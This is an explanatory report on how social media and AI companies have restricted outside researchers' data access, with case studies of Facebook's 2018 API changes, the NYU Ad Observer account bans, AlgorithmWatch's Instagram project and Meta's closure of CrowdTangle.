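# When technology companies cut off outside researchers after embarrassing findings

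## How outsiders study platforms and AI systems, and how companies shut them out

Academics, journalists and nonprofit groups study social media platforms and AI systems from outside the companies that run them. They have measured hate speech, disinformation and political advertising on platforms, and now test chatbots for bias and harmful answers. Most of this work depends on access that the companies grant and can withdraw. Several companies have withdrawn it after embarrassing findings. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements, and X, formerly Twitter, sued a nonprofit group that had reported a rise in hate speech.

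Here, a closure is any step that ends or sharply limits outsiders' ability to study a system. It is retaliatory if the company took it because of a damaging finding. This is hard for outsiders to establish, because the company will usually give another reason, which may be true. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as unusual because the industry that governments might regulate also generates and controls the evidence they would use to regulate it. The paper compares this to a world in which only oil and gas companies held data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

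### Routes of access

An application programming interface (API) lets a program request data from a company's system. In an example from the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, a researcher sends a search term and gets back the number of matching posts. APIs are convenient and can provide a great deal of data. Ohme and colleagues (2023) note in *Digital Trace Data Collection for Social Media Effects Research* that Twitter's academic API once reached back to the platform's first tweets, while a standard account got only the last seven days. But the company decides what to release. Platforms have mostly supplied public posts with their engagement (reactions, comments and shares) and very little on reach, the number of people who saw a post. Many also require researchers to delete any content the company has removed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that these deletions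 make a dataset understate how much harmful content the platform carried, and outsiders have no independent record to check it against.

Scraping means automatically collecting what a website shows its visitors, without using the official API. In *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024), the term includes programs that read a page's code, programs that query the undocumented APIs feeding the page, and browser plugins that volunteers install. Scraping appeals to researchers because it doesn't require the company's cooperation, but a scraper can fail whenever the company rearranges its pages. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers*, a study of the terms of over one hundred social media sites, also found that bans on scraping are very common.

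In data donation, users export their own records or install a tool that captures what the platform showed them. This can give researchers access to private messages and personal feeds, which the commonly used APIs mostly leave out, though some release private data if the user approves. Getting people to finish is difficult. Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data*, asked 913 German Facebook users to donate their data. 725 agreed, but only 345 provided usable files. Most of those who explained why they had failed blamed technical trouble. Donors used Facebook about as often as everyone else, but people who trusted researchers were more likely to donate, so donors may differ from other users in other ways.

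Finally, researchers can open an account and probe the system themselves. On social media this often means using "sock puppets", accounts that a program operates as if it were a user. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used them to record posts as Instagram recommended them in its Explore feed between July and November 2024. Donated data or data scraped later would have missed any posts that had since disappeared. Sock puppets show what the system serves to a given profile, but not how many real people see the same thing.

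A chatbot has no public feed to download, so outsiders look for its failures by sending it prompts, through either the developer's API or the chat window. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that the chat window is difficult and costly to study, while the API is not what ordinary users encounter. Developers also update models silently, so a model may change between tests while keeping the same name. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports the mismatch between API and chat window as its main finding, and cites earlier work in which identical prompts drew different answers from the bare model and from real users' personalized sessions. An AI developer could therefore leave its API open and still make it hard for outsiders to study the product people use.

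### Means of closure

Companies have six main ways of closing these routes, and they often combine them.

- Shutdown. The company switches off an API or research tool for everyone, as Meta did in August 2024 with CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram.
- Price. Access stays on sale at a sum that few research budgets can bear, as at Twitter and Reddit from 2023.
- Account ban. In July 2018 Facebook briefly banned Crimson Hexagon, a large analytics firm, over allegations of improper data use. An AI developer can do the same to someone who tests its model.
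- Contract clause. YouTube's research terms permit work only "on topics approved by YouTube", as Tech Policy Press reported.
- Lawsuit, or a lawyer's letter threatening one.
- Removed or altered feature. The site stays up but loses the element that researchers relied on. In early 2019 Facebook scrambled the code of its pages so that a browser plugin from ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, could no longer pick out the advertisements. Bruns (2019), in *After the ‘APIcalypse’*, recounts several rounds of update and counter-update between the two.

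These measures can have an effect even when a company doesn't use them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that researchers who rely on an API may hesitate to publish findings from scraped data, for fear of losing access to the API. If so, some findings are never published, and there is no ban or lawsuit to show that they are missing.

### Facebook's restrictions of 2018

Researchers usually trace their loss of data access to restrictions that followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal and had little to do with a research finding. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had built a personality-test app that collected data from Facebook accounts. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy interested in targeting voters, and *The Guardian* published its investigation on 17 March 2018. Facebook said up to 87 million people were affected. It also said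 Kogan had obtained the data legitimately, through the channels open to every developer at the time, and broke the rules only when he passed it on. Kogan maintained that he had built the app for Cambridge Analytica and not as a university scholar.

Eighteen days after the article, Facebook's chief technology officer announced nine changes in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2018) and gave a privacy reason for nearly all of them. Apps lost access to event guest lists and wall posts, and to group member lists. Apps that used Facebook Login could no longer request a user's religion, politics, relationship details or reading habits. Facebook disabled the search for people by phone number or email address because scrapers had abused it, and the company believed they could have collected most users' public profiles that way. It also closed Instagram's older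 API the same day.

For researchers, the most important change was to the Pages API. Until then, any app could read the posts and comments on any public page, and much of the academic work on Facebook depended on that access. A team writing in the Columbia Journalism Review recalled that during the 2016 election it could collect every comment on a candidate's page, along with the time and the commenter's screen name. After the change, every app needed Facebook's approval. Netvizz, a free tool that many scholars used, failed the new review, and Facebook did not clarify why.

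This episode is also companies' best argument for closing access. An academic collected the data within the rules, and afterwards the company could not control where it went. An API gives the same data to a careful scholar as to one who will hand the files to a client. Gary King and Nate Persily, who later founded a data-sharing scheme with Facebook, called the affair "an academic scandal as well". Collecting public data, which is much of what researchers want, also raises privacy concerns. *The Great Scrape*, a law review article on scraping and privacy, argues that people keep a privacy interest in personal information even when others can see it.

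Bruns disputes most of this. He argues that if Kogan was acting as a developer, Facebook and Cambridge Analytica are responsible, and calling the affair academic deflects from that. He adds that a rogue operator could buy data from a reseller or scrape it, so the restrictions fell hardest on people who followed the rules. His second point seems stronger than his first, because Kogan showed how easily data could leave Facebook, whatever capacity he was acting in. It is more useful to ask how well each restriction addressed the leak. Kogan's app worked through Facebook Login, so the stricter Login rules addressed it directly. The Pages API carried material that was already public, and Schroepfer's reason for restricting it, that it let apps reach "more data than necessary", is much weaker.

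### The "post-API age"

Deen Freelon, a communication researcher who had written a tool for collecting public Facebook posts, named the new situation in a 2018 essay, "Computational Research in the Post-API Age". He meant that Facebook's restrictions had removed every way to collect its data systematically while complying with its terms of service, the contract users accept when they open an account, not that APIs had vanished. He thought researchers would need several methods, including some that companies oppose.

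Later writers have built the phrase into a chronology. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, distinguish four periods:

| Period | Approximate start | What researchers could get |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-API | Mid-2000s | Little access by program |
| Voluntary API | 2010 | Free or cheap APIs, at the company's discretion |
| Post-API | 2018 | Restricted APIs, then high prices and shutdowns from 2023 |
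| Post-post-API | 2020s | Access that European law obliges the largest platforms to give |

They attribute the tightening partly to large language models, which turned users' posts into valuable training material. Borra, Peeters and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Data Access in the Post-API Age*, instead count three eras, beginning with a "wild west" of open APIs. The boundaries between eras are loose, since Twitter had already forced the closure of TwapperKeeper, a service that gathered tweets on request and shared the datasets publicly, in 2011. Even in the more open years, access depended on the companies' choice to grant it, a condition that the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election studies called "independence by permission".

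### Hacking law and contract in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. If breaking a website's terms amounted to unauthorized access, a researcher with a fake account would risk prosecution. Courts have moved away from that reading. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that a researcher who breaks a site's terms without defeating a technical barrier does not commit the crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited "exceeding" authorized access to entering parts of a computer that are off-limits; using permitted access for a forbidden purpose is not enough. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then held in *hiQ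 v. LinkedIn* (2022) that scraping public pages is not access "without authorization". In August 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the same court found that when a shopper uses an AI browsing assistant on Amazon's site, the shopper, not the assistant's developer, probably "accesses" the site. Brown and colleagues warn that a company can still revoke permission by banning an account or sending a cease-and-desist letter, and that anyone who carries on afterwards may again be liable under the Act.

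A company can sue a researcher for breach of contract even when hacking law doesn't apply, because a person can break an agreement without entering anywhere without permission. The company generally has to prove a valid agreement, a breach and resulting damage. After hiQ's success in the appeals court, a lower court found that its scraping and fake profiles had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Researchers have some defenses. A California court held in 2024 that Meta's terms did not apply to a firm that scraped public pages while logged out, and a company may struggle to show that a noncommercial study damaged it. But personalized feeds, and often chatbots, are available only to people with accounts, so a researcher who wants to see what users see must usually accept the contract first.

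### Five tests for a retaliatory closure

A company's motives are rarely public, so the case for retaliation has to rest on several kinds of evidence. Five tests are useful, though perhaps only the one about evidence from inside the company is decisive.

1. Timing: did the closure come soon after a damaging finding, and had the company planned it earlier? Closeness alone proves little.
2. Inside evidence: do leaked documents, court records or former employees connect the decision to the finding? This is the strongest evidence and the scarcest.
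3. Stated reason: does the company's explanation survive checking? A privacy reason is weak if the data was already public, or if the company goes on selling it.
4. Selectivity: did critics lose access while others in the same position kept it?
5. Replacement: can researchers answer the same question with whatever the company offers instead? A poor replacement shows the harm a closure did more clearly than it shows the motive.

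Facebook's 2018 restrictions are a weak example of retaliation. They came soon after the scandal broke, but journalists had exposed it, not the scholars who lost access, and Facebook had already scheduled the shutdown of Instagram data access for that July. There is little inside evidence of Facebook's motives. Bruns suspects that the company used the scandal to escape scrutiny, but argues mainly from public statements and press reports. Facebook's stated reason is sound for Login but much weaker for public pages. Calendar and ticketing apps lost data along with critics, although Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Facebook gave private companies data with fewer restrictions than the data it gave researchers.

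Social Science One, the replacement scheme that King and Persily founded, kept researchers waiting almost two years for data, and Mimizuka and colleagues report that half of the dataset was missing because of production errors. Its call for proposals also excluded research into Facebook's "internal corporate policies, decisions, or product development", so scholars could not use the scheme to study whether Facebook's own choices had made disinformation worse.

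## Facebook disables the accounts of New York University's political advertising researchers

On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, a doctoral student in computer science at New York University (NYU), and of colleagues who studied political advertising with her. The company objected to Ad Observer, a browser extension that volunteers used to send the team the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook's 2018 restrictions had applied to every developer, but this time the company cut off a single team that had been publishing unflattering results. The team publicly accused Facebook of retaliation.

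### How Ad Observer worked

Facebook keeps a public archive of political advertising as part of its Ad Library. Anyone who advertises about elections, politics or social issues must register and disclose who paid, and Facebook stores those ads for seven years. But an ad enters the archive only if the advertiser declares it political or Facebook's review detects it. Any other political ad disappears from public view when it stops running.

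The NYU team built two tools with similar names. NYU Tandon (2020), the university's engineering school, announced Ad Observatory that September. It was a website where journalists could explore Facebook's archive. Ad Observer was the extension, which collected information missing from the archive.

Volunteers installed the extension in Chrome or Firefox and accepted its terms of use. They could also enter their age group, gender and ethnicity. Whenever Facebook or YouTube showed them an ad, the extension copied the advertiser's name, the line disclosing who had paid, the text, image and link, and the time. It also copied Facebook's explanation of why the person was seeing the ad, which might reveal that the advertiser had targeted "married men". NYU put the ads in a public database.

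According to its download page, Ad Observer would not collect a volunteer's name, Facebook ID, birthday or friend list, or any record of how the volunteer had interacted with an ad. If a volunteer chose to share a demographic profile, the extension attached an identification number to each ad it sent. Under NYU's privacy policy for the tool, that number was not included in the public database. Volunteers could check what the extension had collected in its "My Archive" tab.

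More than 6,500 people had installed Ad Observer by late October 2020. *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021), given to a House subcommittee in September 2021, put the number of volunteers at 16,000. Data from a self-selected group of that size can prove that a particular ad ran without a label, but it can't show what share of all ads did.

### Missing and mislabelled ads

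The team opened a "Missing Ads" page on 22 October 2020, less than two weeks before the presidential election. It included Mitú, a media company for young Latinos, whose Facebook page was running 11 ads for Joe Biden without saying who had paid for them. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Promised To Label Political Ads* (2020) listed other examples from the Daily Wire, a right-wing site, and Chinese state television. Edelson explained that the Biden ads were "paid partnerships", more like an influencer's sponsored posts than ordinary campaign ads, and that the Ad Library did not cover them. She later testified that Facebook also left out ads from organizations it classed as news publishers.

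Her team had already used Facebook's archive to show that 9.7% of political and issue ads placed between May 2018 and June 2019, worth $37 million, ran without proper disclosure. The figure for 2020 was 8.6% at that point.

Edelson told Congress that the volunteers' data showed more than 100,000 ads were missing from the archive. The closest published count, 116,963, comes from *An Audit of Facebook’s Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022), which did not use the extension. The study used the Ad Library's public website, which lists every ad a page is currently running, because the Ad Library API returns only ads already known to be political. From July 2020 to February 2021, a program meant to visit each page's listing daily recorded 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

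The team looked for ads Facebook had missed on pages that clearly belonged to politicians, parties and political committees, because Facebook requires such pages to declare every ad. They counted an undeclared ad as missed if Facebook had not flagged it within 14 days. Three of the researchers also read a random sample of 300 flagged ads from American advertisers and used Facebook's definition of a political ad to judge which had been flagged wrongly.

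| Ads the advertiser had not declared political | Number |
|---|---|
| Political, and Facebook caught them | 32,487 (estimate) |
| Not political, but Facebook took them down | 40,191 (estimate) |
| Political, and Facebook missed them | 116,963 |

The two estimates are rough because they apply the American error rate, 55%, to every country. The three readers also disagreed on 23% of the flagged sample, so part of the problem is Facebook's definition of a political ad. Still, the misses are hard to explain away because they came from the pages that were easiest to recognize, and Facebook caught only 4.9% of the ads those pages had failed to declare.

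Most political advertisers declared their ads, at least in the United States, where Facebook missed under 1% of the ads from these advertisers' pages. In Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia, it missed between 30% and 45%. Facebook suspended political advertising in the United States after the 2020 election. During the suspension, 1,018 pages that had previously run only declared political ads ran 71,426 undeclared ones.

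Le Pochat told WXPR (2021), a public radio station, that Facebook might also wrongly flag a community group's ad for a weekend vaccine drive as political and then take it down.

### From the legal letter to the ban

Facebook says it objected to the extension before there were any findings. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, the company's statement on the ban, Clark (2021) wrote that Facebook had told the researchers in summer 2020, before they launched the tool, that it would break the terms of service. In mid-October, Facebook sent a formal letter giving them 45 days, until 30 November, to stop. It also wanted them to delete the data that volunteers had donated. The "Missing Ads" page went up the following week, and a day later Edelson publicly refused to comply.

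The two sides negotiated for another eight months after the deadline passed. On the evening of 3 August, Facebook disabled the accounts of Edelson, a lead engineer, and Damon McCoy, the professor who ran the project with her. It also disabled the project's apps and pages.

Without accounts, the researchers could no longer use the Ad Library API or CrowdTangle. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team the same year. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy, published Edelson's estimate that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had lost data they received through the project. Some of the affected work measured vaccine misinformation.

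Disabling the accounts cut off the researchers' access to data that Facebook had supplied willingly, but it didn't stop the extension's data collection, which Facebook objected to. The researchers told Fortune (2021) that the extension was still sending them ads.

### Facebook's reasons

Clark wrote that Facebook had acted to stop unauthorized scraping and protect privacy "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, had imposed that order as part of a $5 billion settlement over Cambridge Analytica. MediaPost's *Facebook Tells NYU To Halt Political Research Project* reported that one of Facebook's product directors had also cited the order the previous October, in defense of the legal letter.

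Within two days, the Federal Trade Commission rejected Facebook's suggestion that the consent order required the ban. The acting head of its consumer protection bureau called the suggestion "inaccurate" in a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg, and noted that Facebook had since admitted as much (Levine, 2021, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*). Levine wrote that the order left Facebook free to make exceptions for honest research that served the public. He hoped the company was not using privacy as a "pretext to advance other aims".

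Facebook had already narrowed its position by the time of the letter. A spokesperson had said that the order required the company to run a privacy program, and that the program prohibited what the researchers were doing. Facebook made that rule itself and could have waived it.

A better argument for Facebook applies even if the order didn't forbid the project. Ad Observer resembled the start of the Cambridge Analytica affair. In both cases, academics asked Facebook users to install something that collected data for research. Techdirt (2020) pointed out that NYU's reputation offered little reassurance, since the earlier academic had also worked at a respected university. In a discussion summarized in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook’s excuses for shutting down research ring hollow* (2021), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, found it "blindingly obvious" that the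 project put Facebook at greater legal risk. Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor who had worked in enforcement at another federal agency, saw no case for liability and added that a company with real doubts could have asked the FTC for guidance. Levine's letter supports Mayer on this point, because Levine complained that Facebook had given the agency no notice.

Levine did not rule on whether the extension was safe. Clark had written that it collected usernames, links to profiles, and data about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. Edelson replied that these people were advertisers. Their names are "technically speaking, Facebook user names", she said, but Facebook itself publishes them in the Ad Library. Facebook's spokesperson also suggested that the extension could expose friends who had liked or commented on an ad. Edelson agreed that this would be a privacy problem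 but said the extension read only what was inside the ad's frame.

Outsiders could check this because the code was public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it to its users, as it describes in *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. Mozilla found that the tool collected ads, their targeting details and related data, but not personal posts or information about friends. Mozilla was hardly neutral, since Facebook had disabled one of Mozilla's own advertising tools in 2019. But Clark's statement cites no code or exposed user that contradicts Mozilla's findings.

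This leaves the rule in Facebook's terms that forbids automated collection without its permission. Edelson denied that Ad Observer was a scraper, since it recorded only what a person was already looking at. But it was one under the broad definition that Brown and colleagues use, which includes plugins that volunteers install. So Facebook probably had a sound contractual reason for disabling the accounts and a poor privacy reason, but in public it relied heavily on privacy.

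### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

Ten days after the NYU ban, AlgorithmWatch (2021), a European nonprofit that studies automated systems, disclosed that it had closed a similar project in July. In March 2020 it had launched a browser add-on that copied what Facebook-owned Instagram placed in volunteers' feeds. About 1,500 people installed it over 14 months. Researchers can begin to infer what Instagram's ranking favors by comparing the posts it showed with those it might have shown.

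AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures that showed their bodies in particular ways. PetaPixel's *Facebook Shut Down Research Firm Investigating Instagram’s Algorithm* (2021) said more bluntly that the platform seemed to push users to show more skin. Politicians also seemed to reach more people if their posts contained no text. Süddeutsche Zeitung, a German newspaper, used thousands of the donations to show that far-right posts appeared higher in users' feeds.

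Facebook denied the first two findings. It called the research "flawed in a number of ways" in May 2020 and again cited problems with the method in March 2021, but did not list them either time. AlgorithmWatch conceded that it could not precisely audit the algorithm.

In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting with AlgorithmWatch and told the group that its add-on broke Facebook's terms. Facebook said it would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue and decided that it could not risk going to court against a company worth a trillion dollars. On 13 July it ended the project and deleted its data. Facebook denied having threatened a lawsuit. Its spokesperson said to the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had repeatedly looked for ways to let the work continue without violating privacy.

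Facebook's privacy objection was stronger against AlgorithmWatch than against NYU. A volunteer's Instagram feed contains pictures of friends and strangers who never agreed to take part, and Facebook argued that collecting them violated the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. AlgorithmWatch answered that its server deleted such data immediately on arrival and that the published code showed this. Immediate deletion greatly reduces the harm, but the add-on still sent the data. According to Mozilla, Ad Observer never collected anything comparable.

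### Was it retaliation?

The timing of the NYU case is mixed evidence that Facebook was reacting to the team's findings. Facebook sent its legal letter before the "Missing Ads" page appeared, so the letter can't have been a response to that page, though the team had already criticized the Ad Library. The timing of the ban is more suspicious. According to the Knight Institute, Facebook disabled the accounts hours after Edelson told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Clark did not explain why Facebook acted that day, eight months after its own deadline. Facebook made its demand to AlgorithmWatch about two months after the second exchange over findings and nearly a year after the first.

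Nobody has produced an internal document that ties either decision to a finding. The nearest evidence is secondhand, from Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, in which a researcher who had discussed such tools with Facebook employees for years wrote that the company "clearly also looks at" what research might do to its reputation and finances. This describes a general attitude that many companies would share.

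It is also unclear whether Facebook singled out its critics. The Markup, an investigative newsroom, was still running a similar panel, Citizen Browser, when Facebook banned the NYU team. The Markup (2021) had used that panel to show that Facebook still promoted political groups after telling Congress it would stop. Facebook also pursued people who had published nothing against it, including, as AlgorithmWatch reported, the creator of a program that automates Instagram likes. Both facts fit uneven enforcement of Facebook's ban on automation better than they fit a campaign against critics. However, the choice of penalty looks punitive. Edelson told The Markup that a company worried about the extension would have sued or blocked it by technical means. Facebook had used technical means to block ProPublica's tool in 2019.

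Earlier in 2021, Facebook had offered the NYU team a replacement dataset on how advertisers targeted their ads before the 2020 election. Clark described it as more comprehensive than the team's own data. The team declined, and Edelson objected that Facebook's dataset covered only three months and left out every ad that fewer than 100 people had seen. The team could not have used it to identify political ads that Facebook had failed to recognize, or to study advertising after the election.

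It is therefore plausible that Facebook retaliated against the NYU researchers, mostly because of when and how it banned them, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The evidence that Facebook retaliated against AlgorithmWatch is weaker.

### What became of the research

Eight weeks after the ban, Facebook had still not restored the accounts, and Edelson asked Congress for a law to protect researchers who collect data directly from platforms. The team still published some of its most damaging work because it already had the data. A study in September 2021 found that posts from sources of misinformation drew six times as much engagement as factual news during the 2020 election. The audit of political ads appeared that December, using records the team had finished collecting months before the ban.

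Ad Observer was last updated in November 2022, according to Mozilla's add-on page. Edelson became chief technologist of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. She then became an assistant professor at Northeastern University, where she still studies how harmful content spreads online, according to the university's page *Laura Edelson*.

AlgorithmWatch's partner newsrooms kept anonymized copies of the Instagram data, but AlgorithmWatch could not add to them. By August 2021 it was collecting donated data on YouTube's recommendations instead.

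## Meta closes CrowdTangle

For several years, CrowdTangle was the main tool outsiders used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and, after renaming itself Meta, shut it down on 14 August 2024. The closure took more than three years, whereas the NYU researchers lost their accounts in a single evening. Reporters obtained emails in which executives complained about what CrowdTangle was revealing.

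### What CrowdTangle measured

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur started CrowdTangle in 2011 to build online communities for progressive nonprofits on top of Facebook. But its most successful product was software that measured activity on pages and groups, according to a New York Times column republished by The Japan Times (2022). Publishers began to pay for the software, which let editors see which stories were spreading fastest and commission similar ones.

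CrowdTangle counted engagement on public posts. Users could search for posts, track the growth of a page or group, or enter a web address to see how often people had shared it. Apart from video views, it had no data on reach, the number of people who had seen a post.

Facebook bought CrowdTangle in November 2016 for an undisclosed sum. Poynter (2016) reported that its customers by then included BuzzFeed, The New York Times and ESPN. In its statement, Facebook discussed serving publishers, who used the tool to "surface stories that matter, measure their social performance and identify influencers", and did not mention outside scrutiny. In 2017 Facebook made CrowdTangle free, and thousands of new users joined.

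Silverman (2022), in *Testimony of Brandon Silverman*, told a Senate subcommittee that in 2018 his CrowdTangle team took on a new mission of making Facebook the world's most transparent social media platform, and opened the tool to academics. Hundreds of research papers used its data. In 2020, local election boards across the United States used it to look for misleading voting information.

Science Feedback, a French fact-checking group, used CrowdTangle data to check whether Facebook penalized pages that repeatedly shared false stories, as it claimed to. Poynter (2022) reported that traffic to a page fell by about half if it shared two false stories within 90 days, then recovered when the 90 days were up. So Facebook was enforcing its policy, but the group saw no sign that offenders changed their behavior.

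### Kevin Roose's top-ten lists

The findings that troubled executives most were much simpler. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, used CrowdTangle to list the ten link posts from American pages that had drawn the most engagement in the previous day. In July 2020 he set up a Twitter account to publish the list daily. In the list for 20 July 2020, reproduced by Social Media Today, Fox News and the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro had three places each, and only one of the ten posts came from an obviously left-wing page, Occupy Democrats.

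At the time, Republican politicians were accusing Facebook of suppressing conservatives, but the lists seemed to show the opposite. Facebook's critics even took the lists as evidence that its algorithm favored the right.

John Hegeman, who ran Facebook's News Feed, replied publicly that month. He accepted that Roose's data was accurate but said that it measured the wrong thing. The better measure, he argued, was reach. He published some reach lists for comparison, and Business Insider's *Conservative outlets regularly have the top-performing posts on Facebook* (2020) set out the top five for 5 July:

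| Rank | By engagement | By reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Franklin Graham | Los Angeles Times |
| 2 | Ben Shapiro | MSNBC |
| 3 | Breitbart | Ranker |
| 4 | ForAmerica | BuzzFeed |
| 5 | CNN | ABC News |

The lists have no names in common, but they differ in what they rank as well as in their use of reach. Roose ranked individual posts from pages, while Hegeman ranked links by the total number of people who had seen each one, no matter who had posted it. A newspaper article that thousands of people shared separately could top Hegeman's list without appearing on Roose's.

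### Engagement, reach and views

Even when both lists rank the same posts, they can come out in opposite orders. Suppose three posts go up on the same day, and nobody responds to any of them more than once. The figures here are invented:

| Post | People who saw it | Share who responded | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator on immigration | 500,000 | 12% | 60,000 |
| Broadcaster on a hurricane | 4,000,000 | 1% | 40,000 |
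| Recipe video | 9,000,000 | 0.2% | 18,000 |

The commentator ranks first by engagement but last by reach. The recipe reached 18 times as many people, but few of them felt strongly enough to respond. A list like Roose's therefore ranks pages with passionate followers higher.

Facebook's objection was sound, and the company had other good points. Alex Schultz, then Facebook's head of analytics, wrote in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020) that posts by pages were a minority of what appeared on Facebook, and that political content made up only about 6% of what Americans saw. He also showed that the lists depended on Roose's decision to count only posts with links. When Schultz ranked pages by engagement on all their posts, Joe Biden and Donald Trump entered the top ten and Shapiro dropped out. Facebook later said that posts with links made up under 13% of all views,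 so Roose was ranking a small part of the feed.

Silverman seems to have agreed with some of this. He told the Senate that people had misinterpreted his team's data to build a "misleading narrative" that prominent outlets repeated for months. He also told The New York Times that similar lists in other countries typically featured cute animals or less partisan news.

However, outsiders could not check the figures Facebook offered instead, because only its employees could see reach. Journalists could rebuild Roose's list on any day, but they had to accept Hegeman's and Schultz's lists on trust, for dates that Facebook had picked. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, sought independent evidence by surveying 173 people about their feeds. Owen (2020) reported that 54% of them saw no news in their first ten posts, and that mainstream reporting was the most common kind of news. Owen acknowledged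 that the sample was too small to settle the argument. Her list of most-seen publishers fell between Facebook's reach list and one of Roose's, with mainstream outlets at the top and some partisan ones below.

Facebook's measure, reach, can also mislead because it counts a person once however often a site appears in their feed. The Markup measured the effect with its Citizen Browser panel, which by then had 1,315 paid Facebook users. Its *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) ranked websites by how many panelists had seen a link to them and by how many times the links had appeared. Between July and September 2021, links to Twitter reached 784 panelists but appeared only 4,251 times, about five times per panelist. The Daily Wire, Shapiro's site, ranked 144th by reach but ninth by appearances, with 7,674. Facebook showed one woman in New Mexico articles from Newsmax, a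 far-right site, 1,065 times, according to The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021).

Engagement shows how much people react to something, reach shows how many people see it, and total views show how many times it is seen. Anyone asking whether Facebook shows a minority of its users a lot of partisan material would want total views, but neither Roose nor Facebook ranked by that measure.

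### The dispute inside Facebook

Hegeman had said in July 2020 that Facebook was looking at making reach data public through CrowdTangle, which would have answered the company's own objection. Several executives favored the idea, hoping that reporters would cite reach instead of engagement. But Silverman replied in an email that his team had already tested the feature, and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of those lists too. Facebook never added the reach leaderboard, which he wrote "isn't a total win from a comms point of view", according to Nieman Lab.

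The emails became public in July 2021, when Roose, who had interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees, published an account of the dispute. Much of the correspondence, which Gizmodo summarized, followed a September 2020 article in The Economist that used CrowdTangle data to argue that Facebook's feed favored partisan outlets. John Pinette, the head of global communications, sent colleagues an email titled "The trouble with CrowdTangle". Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, replied that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". Schultz argued that Facebook should compile reports itself. If the company offered more data for people to search, he wrote, "you will get different, exciting, negative stories in my opinion".

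*Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reports that in April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees on a video call that Facebook was breaking up their team. CrowdTangle would move into the division that dealt with misinformation and hate speech, some staff would go elsewhere, and Silverman would no longer manage it day to day. He left the company that October.

Brian Boland, the vice president who had overseen CrowdTangle, told Roose that colleagues had been enthusiastic about the tool "until it became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like". Boland could describe the change of mood among executives, but he had resigned in November 2020, before they split up the team.

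Silverman, who worked at Facebook at the time, gives a more measured account. He credited the company with providing four years of freedom and resources when many platforms were doing nothing. In his Senate testimony he said that embarrassing uses of the data had made it harder to get staff or launch features, and had supplied "constant ammunition to executives who are skeptical about transparency". But he also described conflicting legal requirements and fierce competition for resources. He thought the biggest problem was that YouTube, TikTok and others released almost nothing and so escaped most of the criticism. Colleagues at Facebook often asked whether they would be better off doing the same.

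Facebook denied trying to bury the tool. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the executives had been discussing how to correct the way journalists interpreted the data. He told Axios that the reorganization was meant to "better integrate CrowdTangle into the product team focused on transparency" (*Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*).

### Facebook's own list of popular posts

In August 2021 Facebook followed Schultz's recommendation and began publishing a quarterly report ranking the 20 domains, links, pages and posts seen by the most Americans. In *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021), Stepanov presented it as a complement to CrowdTangle and wrote that friends and family accounted for 57% of what people saw, and the leading news domains for 0.31% of views. The most popular pages dealt with pets, cooking and family life. The top link, with 87.2 million views, led to an obscure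 site that charged people to spend time with former Green Bay Packers football players (WIRED, *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing*, 2021).

Facebook called this its first such report, but it had prepared and withheld an earlier one covering January to March. The New York Times obtained a copy within days. According to *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*, carried by Qatar Tribune, the most-viewed link that quarter was a newspaper article about a Florida doctor who died two weeks after a coronavirus vaccination. Nearly 54 million American accounts saw it. The medical examiner later found too little evidence to say whether the vaccine had contributed to the death, but far fewer people saw that update. A page run by The Epoch Times, which spreads right-wing conspiracy theories, ranked 19th among pages.

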